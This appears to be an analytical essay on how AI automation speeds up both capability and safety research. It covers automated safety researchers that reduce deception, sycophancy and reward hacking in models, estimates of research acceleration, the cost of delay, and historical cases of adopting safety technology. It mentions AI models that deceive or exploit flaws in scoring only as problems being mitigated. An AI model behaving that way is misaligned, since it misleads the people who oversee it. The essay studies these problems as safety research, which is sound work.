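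The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, with the lowest figure for sycophancy and the highest for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. They did not significantly reduce the models' scores on three tests of general ability. They also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The agents cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed 20%. This comparison favors the agents because they made more than 150 attempts in one run, while the researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing a score. Anthropic says the agents' best method for deception was only 20% better than the best human one.

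Anthropic also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap on the same ten problems, nearly as much as the 72% that the released version achieved. This is encouraging for a cautious developer, which might use a model it already trusts to improve a stronger one it doesn't trust.

Good scores in a small experiment may not carry over to a real product. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, much as people may one day have to supervise AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weaker one, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers reached 0.23 after a week of tuning existing methods, while nine agents reached 0.97 in five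 days, for about $18,000. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, it gained half a point, which could easily have been chance, though they suspect they applied the idea badly.

Another version of Chen and colleagues' paper has the narrower title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* and warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research, and that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive further training. Wen and colleagues think the main obstacle in safety research is shifting from coming up with and testing ideas to designing good measurements. If so, AI can already speed up a large part of safety research, but progress will depend on how quickly people can make vague questions precise.

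### A shorter wait that costs more

Suppose that AI will reach a dangerous level of capability in 24 months, but that researchers will not know how to make such a system safe for 30 months. A cautious laboratory would stop there at 24 months and wait six more.

Now suppose AI makes capability research four times as fast and safety research three times as fast. The danger point then arrives in 24/4 = 6 months, and safety is ready in 30/3 = 10 months. A cautious actor has to wait only four months instead of six, but it falls further behind, because a rival that keeps going makes as much progress in those four months as it used to make in 16.

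If a is the speed-up of capability research and b the speed-up of safety research, the progress given up, in months at the old speed, is

a × (30/b − 24/a) = 30a/b − 24.

Only the ratio of the two speed-ups matters. If AI doubles the speed of both or makes both ten times as fast, the price stays at six months of progress. With capability research four times as fast, the results are:

| Speed-up of safety research | Safety ready after | Wait | Progress given up, in months at the old speed |
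|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 15 months | 9 months | 36 |
| 3 times | 10 months | 4 months | 16 |
| 4 times | 7.5 months | 1.5 months | 6 |
| 5 times | 6 months | none | 0 |

How much this matters to the laboratory depends on what it is competing for. If customers have signed one-year contracts, a four-month wait may lose fewer of them than a six-month wait. In a decisive race, the rival's extra progress matters more.

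Faster research also leaves everyone else less time to prepare. If research speeds up fourfold, a legislature that had 24 months before the danger point has six, and AI will not make it pass laws four times as fast. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) call this problem adaptation lag in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. They thought most of the safety practices they recommended would take more than two years to prepare.

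### How much AI speeds up AI research

The speed-ups in the example are invented, but METR has tried to measure the actual speed-up in capability research. Between August and October 2026, its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main estimate, which is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

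That interval understates the uncertainty. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but outsiders can't check that figure because of Anthropic's redactions. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) does not explain the acceleration.

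If progress has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Progress comes from both better methods and more training compute. If each used to supply half and only methods have sped up, they must improve three times as fast for total progress to double.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, progress grows with the square root of labour. Tripling it therefore takes nine times as much labour.
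3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour.

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, allows for uncertainty in the first two steps and puts the initial increase at four to nine times and today's at perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. This is weak confirmation, because people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI but believed it had made them faster, according to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025). AI has improved enormously since then, but people may be no better at judging its effect on their productivity.

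A cautious company might also notice the acceleration late. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for risks from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

A matching estimate for safety research would require an agreed measure of safety progress, which nobody has. METR's estimate also relies heavily on tasks with clear answers, where AI should help most. The estimate shows that automation is speeding up capability research at a leading laboratory, but it doesn't show whether safety research is keeping up.

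### Making good use of a delay

In September 2026, Amodei gave this acceleration as one of his two main reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. If left unchecked, this process could move faster than people's ability to understand and control the results.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, so researchers could have learned little about the dangers by studying them. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes one or two extra years of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

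Automation strengthens the case that extra time would be useful. In the worked example, the six-month wait before automation allowed six months of safety research, while the four-month wait with automation allows the equivalent of 12 months at the earlier pace. That is twice as much safety work, but the laboratory gives up more than two and a half times as much progress by waiting.

A developer can improve this trade by using its best model for safety research before capability research. Anthropic took a small step in that direction in November. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

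Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day delay hopelessly inadequate. Even if six more generations of models remained before humans lost control, and nothing else advanced meanwhile, the delays would add only 84 days. This criticism of the delay's length is fair, but it leaves out what Anthropic could do in that time. If the new model tripled the speed of safety research, Anthropic could do as much in 14 days as it previously did in six weeks, and as much in 90 days as in nine months. Older models could continue capability research throughout, so the rule would slow that research without stopping it.

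### Computing power for safety

Cheap AI labour makes computing power for experiments more valuable, and a laboratory can decide how to divide it. Suppose a cautious laboratory raises the share it uses for safety research from 5% to 20% and uses the rest for capability research. If labour stays the same and the speed of research grows with the square root of computing power, as in Cotra's reasoning, safety research becomes twice as fast, while capability research slows by only 8%. The proportional gain is much larger than the loss because safety research started with a small share.

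Part of safety research may still depend on human judgement that AI cannot speed up. In the worked example, suppose that such judgement takes 6 of the 30 months, and that AI does the other 24 months of work six times as fast. The safety work then takes 6 + 24/6 = 10 months, as before. Doubling the speed of the automated part reduces this to eight months. By then, a rival that kept its own split is ahead by 8 months of progress at the old speed, instead of 16. More computing power could never bring the total below six months, so the laboratory would also need more people who can design tests and judge the results.

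Competition makes a laboratory less likely to choose such a split, because the laboratory keeps most of the commercial benefit of its capability research but shares the benefit of its safety research with everyone. A rule for all laboratories could set a minimum share for safety, and embedded evaluators could check that laboratories meet it. The evaluators would have to watch for capability research relabelled as safety research, since some work serves both purposes. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it safer and more useful.

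### Sharing safety results

Laboratories can also save time by dividing up safety research. Suppose two laboratories each face the same 30 months of work and can split half of it. Each then needs 15 + 7.5 = 22.5 months, so at the original speeds they would finish the safety work before the danger point. If AI sped up capability research fourfold and safety research threefold, they would have to wait 1.5 months instead of four.

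Amodei expects other companies to adopt published safety methods, and those that require few resources seem the most likely to spread. The method that Claude Sonnet 5 found for the early version of Opus 4.8 needed only about 2,400 training examples, so even a company in a hurry could use something similar. Publication could still lead to risk compensation if fear of an accident was holding that company back, because the company might take more risks once it felt safer.

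Sharing a method for reducing deception mostly helps with safety, but an automated researcher that can raise safety scores could probably learn to raise other scores too. Anthropic has released the code for its automated safety researchers. This lets others use them on their own models, but it may also help someone build a better automated capabilities researcher.

### Whether speeding up any application shortens the time available

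Some people object that speeding up any AI application, even a protective one, brings dangerous AI closer. Forethought replies that the effect depends on the application. A negotiation tool, for example, contributes almost nothing to AI research. It might speed up AI development by attracting investment, or slow it down by drawing talented people away from more central work. Either effect is probably small compared with the benefit of a well-chosen tool.

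The objection is much stronger for automated research, because methods that automate safety research may also help automate capability research. Forethought accepts this as a drawback to weigh against the benefit of having the tool sooner. Suppose a new tool raises the speed of safety research from 3 to 5 times the normal rate and, as a side effect, raises that of capability research from 4 to 4.5 times. The danger point then comes after 5.3 months instead of 6, but the progress a cautious laboratory gives up falls from 16 months to 3. If the tool instead raised both speeds by a quarter, the danger point would come after 4.8 months, leaving legislators less time to prepare, and the cautious laboratory would still give up 16 months of progress.

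## Who adopts new tools first

A tool that makes careful work easier helps cautious actors only if they use it. Suppose companies release one new AI model a year and a regulator can assess one a year. A new tool would let the companies release two a year and the regulator assess four. If both adopted it immediately, the regulator would have time to spare. But if the companies adopt it immediately and the regulator takes two years, the companies will have released four models by then and the regulator will have assessed two. Clearing the backlog takes another year, so for most of three years people use models that the regulator has not checked, even though the tool speeds up checking more than building.

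### Money and disruption

The political scientist Michael Horowitz developed adoption capacity theory to explain which armed forces take up new ways of fighting, and he applies it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). Under this theory, adoption depends on how much money an innovation requires and how much the organisation has to change. Change is hardest when it disrupts what the organisation regards as its main task or threatens the status of its leading members, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

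Horowitz's best example is the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented it but was so attached to battleships that it first valued carriers mainly for launching aircraft as spotters for them. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships and saw that a carrier could strike by itself. The cost kept poorer countries out, and the Soviet Union tried for decades but found carriers too difficult to run. Militaries can resist AI in the same way. The US military readily took up Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse drone footage, because it threatened nobody's position. It did not fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off and land on a carrier by itself.

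The theory is about armed forces, but its two conditions suggest how other organisations might behave:

| | Money | Freedom to change | Tools it would probably adopt early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Plenty | Little | Those that speed up existing work |
| Regulator | Little | Little | Cheap ones that fit existing inspections |
| Start-up | Little at first | Plenty | Cheap ones, however disruptive |
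| Young armed group | Little | Plenty | Cheap ones, however disruptive |
| Long-established armed group | Some | Little | Those that suit its usual tactics |

If this is right, falling prices help start-ups and young armed groups more than regulators, because those groups mainly lacked money, while regulators would still have to change their procedures. The theory does not predict that cautious AI laboratories will be slow, because they are young companies whose staff already use AI for much of their work. The widest gap in adoption is therefore likely to be between the laboratories and the officials who oversee them.

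The evidence on armed groups is disputed. FPRI's *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (2008) notes that the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, three of the most successful groups of an earlier era, were slow to adopt suicide bombing. Only Fatah, part of the PLO, ever did, almost two decades after others had started. Horowitz's *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, which also covers groups that never used the tactic, finds that the organisational change it required strongly influenced which groups adopted it.

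In *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, Gilli and Gilli (2015) object to how Horowitz measured flexibility in his 233 groups. He counted the years from each group's founding to 2006, even for groups that had disbanded long before. Of the 41 groups that adopted the tactic, 18 formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and their founders may already have wanted to use it. He also treated every group that did not adopt it as unable to, when some may not have wanted to. These objections seem strong enough to set the statistical result aside. They weaken the general theory less, since Gilli and Gilli found in other work that organisational difficulties slow the spread of drone warfare.

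### The miners' safety lamp

In 1812 a methane explosion killed 92 men and boys at Felling colliery near Gateshead. Local campaigners asked the chemist Humphry Davy for help, and in 1815 he and the engineer George Stephenson separately invented lamps for gassy mines. Davy enclosed the flame in fine wire gauze, which let gas in to burn but absorbed so much heat that the flame normally could not spread to the air outside.

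The gassiest collieries in the north of England soon adopted the lamp, but explosions continued. *Coal Mines Inspection*, a Victorian history, reports that a parliamentary committee in 1835 counted 447 deaths in the 18 years before the lamp and 538 in the 18 years after it. The committee attributed the increase to greater output, larger workings and the opening of gassier seams. John Buddle, a leading colliery manager, had already told the House of Lords that miners were removing pillars of coal they could not have mined without the lamp.

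This is the best-known case of people using a safety device to take more risk, but the data are poor. The committee admitted that it could not get accurate figures, and many counties sent none. Coroners also began to investigate mining deaths much more often from about 1814, so the records probably miss more deaths from before the lamp than from after it. James (2015) reports in *Safety Underground* that deaths per million tons of coal in the north-east rose steeply until 1815, then fell just as steeply and kept declining, except in 1844. The lamp probably made each ton of coal safer to dig, but it is uncertain whether it raised the total number of deaths.

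Mine owners were less interested in safety measures that did not produce more coal. A committee in South Shields spent three years investigating mining accidents and concluded, according to The Spectator's 1843 review, *Report of the South Shields Committee on Accidents in Coal-Mines*, that collieries relied far too much on lamps and neglected ventilation, which was safer but required expensive extra shafts. One colliery ventilated at least 70 miles of passages through a single pit. The committee also found that no northern mine had adopted the lamp Parliament's committee had recommended five years earlier, the only one to pass its tests without an explosion. The lamp was hard to work by because its light was smoky and a sudden movement of the hand could put it out.

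### Radar in fog

Merchant ships began to carry radar after the Second World War. It showed officers ships miles away in fog, which gave them more time to avoid a collision. It also made them more willing to keep up speed, although international rules required a moderate speed in fog.

In July 1956 the Italian liner Andrea Doria was travelling through fog off Massachusetts at nearly 22 knots when the Swedish liner Stockholm struck it, killing 51 people. Both crews had seen the other ship on radar. Andrea Doria's crew first saw Stockholm about 17 nautical miles away, which gave them about 25 minutes at a combined speed of 40 knots. Without radar, in half a mile of visibility, they would have had 45 seconds. But each crew misjudged the other ship's course, and nobody on Andrea Doria plotted the successive radar positions, which would have shown the danger. Radar was more useful to crews that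 took the care to plot positions, but a crew in a hurry could use it without doing so.

Governments responded in 1960 by adding to the rules that having radar did not excuse a ship from slowing down in fog. In 1967 they introduced separate lanes in the Dover Strait for ships going in opposite directions, at first as advice and later as a requirement. The International Maritime Organization counts 60 collisions in the strait between 1956 and 1960 and 16 in a similar period twenty years later. Radar had tempted captains to hurry, but stations on shore also began using it to watch for ships going the wrong way, which helped the authorities enforce the lanes.

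Sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that shipping companies tended to turn safety improvements into speed. The evidence comes largely from individual accidents. No one records the ships that pass safely because of radar, so it is hard to say whether radar prevented more collisions than it helped cause. The fall in collisions at Dover is better documented, but the lanes, shore stations and better equipment all arrived within a few years of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

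### The telegraph and diplomatic crises

The electric telegraph cut the time a message took to cross a continent from days or weeks to hours. Newspapers and merchants used it eagerly, while foreign ministries had to fit it into a system that had relied on ambassadors to act without instructions. It was also expensive. When a lasting Atlantic cable opened in 1866, a 20-word message cost £20.

Slow communication has sometimes caused fighting. In June 1812 Britain announced it would lift trade restrictions that had angered the United States, but Congress declared war two days later, weeks before the news could arrive. A telegraph might have delayed that war, although the two countries also disagreed about Britain's seizure of sailors from American ships.

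In other crises, slow communication may have helped. In November 1861 an American warship stopped a British mail steamer, the Trent, and removed two envoys from the Confederacy, the southern side in the American Civil War. An earlier Atlantic cable had failed, so the news took 19 days to reach London, and Britain's demand for the envoys' release took more than two weeks to reach Washington. By the time the American government agreed to release them in late December, tempers had cooled. In July 1914, by contrast, Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to answer an ultimatum, and Britain was at war 12 days after the ultimatum was issued.

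In *Under the Wire* (2003), David Nickles argues that the telegraph tended to shorten diplomatic crises and leave officials less time to think. The comparison between 1861 and 1914 fits this argument but does not prove it, because alliances and railway timetables for moving armies also pushed governments to act quickly in 1914. Prince Albert softened the British demand overnight in the Trent affair, so a useful review need not take weeks. A foreign ministry with faster communications could have kept a fixed period for such reviews, but only if its rival did not strike first.

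### Steam-boiler inspection

Nineteenth-century steam boilers often exploded because of corrosion, poor construction or faulty safety valves. A trained inspector could find many of these faults, but explosions were rare in any one factory, so an owner who paid for inspections might never see a benefit. In the 1850s a group of Manchester engineers and manufacturers founded an association to inspect its members' boilers, and companies soon sold inspection together with insurance. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought this business to the United States in 1866.

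Suppose a boiler has a 1 in 100 chance of exploding each year, an explosion would cost its owner £1,000, and a £2 yearly inspection cuts the chance to 1 in 500. Inspection reduces the owner's average yearly loss from £10 to £2. An insurer can charge £6 a year for inspection and cover, which is less than the £10 the owner would lose on average without them, and keep £2 after paying for the inspection and the expected claims. If it insures 1,000 boilers, it will also see about two explosions a year and can learn what causes them, which the owner of one boiler can't do.

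Inspection companies reported far fewer explosions among the boilers they inspected than among others. Part of the difference probably arose because careful owners were more likely to buy insurance, so it does not measure how much the inspections achieved. Some owners also had no insurance. After a boiler explosion killed 58 people at a Massachusetts shoe factory in 1905, the state made its own rules for boilers, and American engineers later published a national code.

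Of the four cases, this one most clearly shows care spreading because it saved owners money. Lamps let owners produce more coal and radar let them keep to a timetable, even if they weren't careful, but boiler owners had to let an inspector in to get the cheaper insurance. AI insurers would find this harder to copy, because a catastrophe could bankrupt them and they could not learn from two catastrophes a year.

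### AI in government and in business

The US Government Accountability Office reported in July 2025 that AI uses at 11 federal agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, rose from 32 to 282. Agencies told the office that they struggled to comply with existing federal policies and to get enough technical resources and money. Horowitz's theory would predict these kinds of obstacles.

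The Census Bureau found that the share of American businesses using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in early August 2025. About a quarter of businesses in the information sector used it, roughly ten times the share in hotels and restaurants. Doctors work in one of the most heavily regulated sectors, yet the American Medical Association found that 66% of those it surveyed used AI in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier. An individual doctor can start using AI to draft notes without waiting for a hospital to reorganise.

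These surveys count different things, so they cannot show how far government lags behind business. An agency with 100 minor uses may depend on AI less than a start-up with one. The surveys also predate the much more capable systems of 2026. Still, they do not support the view that business always moves first and government last. In AI adoption, a software company may well differ more from a restaurant than from a well-funded agency.

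Utah has moved quickly to allow AI prescribing while keeping its regulatory checks. Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026 that the state had approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The company says this is the first such scheme in the United States. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

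The acne system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and the supervision loosens in stages:

1. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. Doctors review the decisions afterwards, up to the 500th patient.
3. Doctors then check a weekly sample.

The stages roughly match what the results can show. If doctors found no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, since a system with that rate would have about a 5% chance of making none in 100 cases. After 500 clean cases, the equivalent limit is 0.6%. Neither result would reveal a harm that affects one patient in 10,000. That is tolerable for acne creams, which seldom do serious damage, but not for an AI system that controls a power grid. The scheme therefore suits risks that show up early and do little harm while doctors are still learning. Regulators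 could use the same approach for many AI tools they use in their own work, such as those that sort accident reports, because staff can compare the tools' answers with their own before relying on them.

### How capabilities spread as costs fall

A slow adopter also has to consider who else will be able to afford a tool by the time the adopter is ready to use it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects of making AI training more cost-efficient. The access effect lets more actors train a model that reaches a given level of performance. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect lets each actor train a better model for the same money. The largest investors therefore reach new capabilities first, followed by smaller companies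 and eventually individuals, by which time the largest investors usually have something better.

The leaders' advantage shrinks if performance reaches a point where a better model is no more useful, as it did for programs that read handwritten digits in the early 2000s. But in a direct contest, such as high-speed share trading, even a small lead can remain very valuable. Pilz and colleagues initially assume that everyone's spending stays constant and everyone has the same methods. In a longer version of the paper, they note that the largest investors have raised their spending fastest and may keep their best methods secret, which widens their lead. Leaders can also end their advantage by publishing a model for anyone to download.

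Most users never train a model, so the price of using one matters more to them than the price of training one. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a set of tests has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 million in AI use today would cost $10,000 in about 22 months (ln(100)/ln(13) ≈ 1.8 years).

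The answer depends on the kind of task and how new the capability is:

| Yearly fall in cost | Where the figure comes from | Time from $1 million to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7-fold | Two years after AI first reaches a score | 36 months |
| 7-fold | Slowest estimate for game-based puzzles | 28 months |
| 13-fold | Average | 22 months |
| 19-fold | Fastest estimate for mathematics | 19 months |
| 75-fold | Just after AI first reaches a score | 13 months |

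Prices fall fastest at first. If the quarterly rate of decline slows steadily from the fastest figure to the slowest over two years, a new capability would take about 16 months to become 100 times cheaper. Other estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which prices fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold a year on another. At the lower rate, a 100-fold drop would take almost four years. Test questions are also easier to price than real work, and companies may be selling AI at a loss, so 22 months is a rough guide.

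One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that real work includes retries, checks and a person who approves the result, and expected those costs to fall much more slowly than the price of the AI. This could put careful users at a disadvantage. Suppose the $1 million task also needs $50,000 of human checking. At first, a careful user pays only 5% more than a hasty one who skips the checking. Once the AI costs $10,000, the careful user pays $60,000, six times as much as the hasty one, who can now easily undercut them. Cheaper automated checking would reduce this gap, as long as it was reliable.

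### What this means for a head start

A head start, such as early access to a model that finds software flaws, helps defenders most while few attackers can afford the same capability. If a government department took two years to approve and install a $1 million capability, the price would by then have fallen to about $5,900, which many more attackers could pay. If the department took only six months, the price would still be about $277,000.

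A company that sells access to a model can refuse dangerous requests, so price is not the only barrier. That protection weakens once people can run a similar model on their own computers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best downloadable models that can run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models on several measures. If that gap persists, defenders should plan for about a year before someone can use a capability without any company's permission. Some specialised capabilities may take longer to spread, but others may need little computing power.

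A cautious leader can keep gaining head starts because it reaches each new capability before its followers do. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers use this time to find out how their models could be misused and to build defences. But a stronger model may not help much where attack is far easier than defence. It might not find a cure, for example, for a poison that a weaker model had designed. In such cases, keeping the capability from spreading would matter more than using it first.

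Some of the preparation can happen before a capability exists. A health ministry that wants AI to search hospital software for flaws could decide now who may run the search, which systems it may touch and who will install the repairs. The ministry could practise with a weaker model and switch to a better one when it arrives. It would then have less to change in the months when its head start is most valuable.
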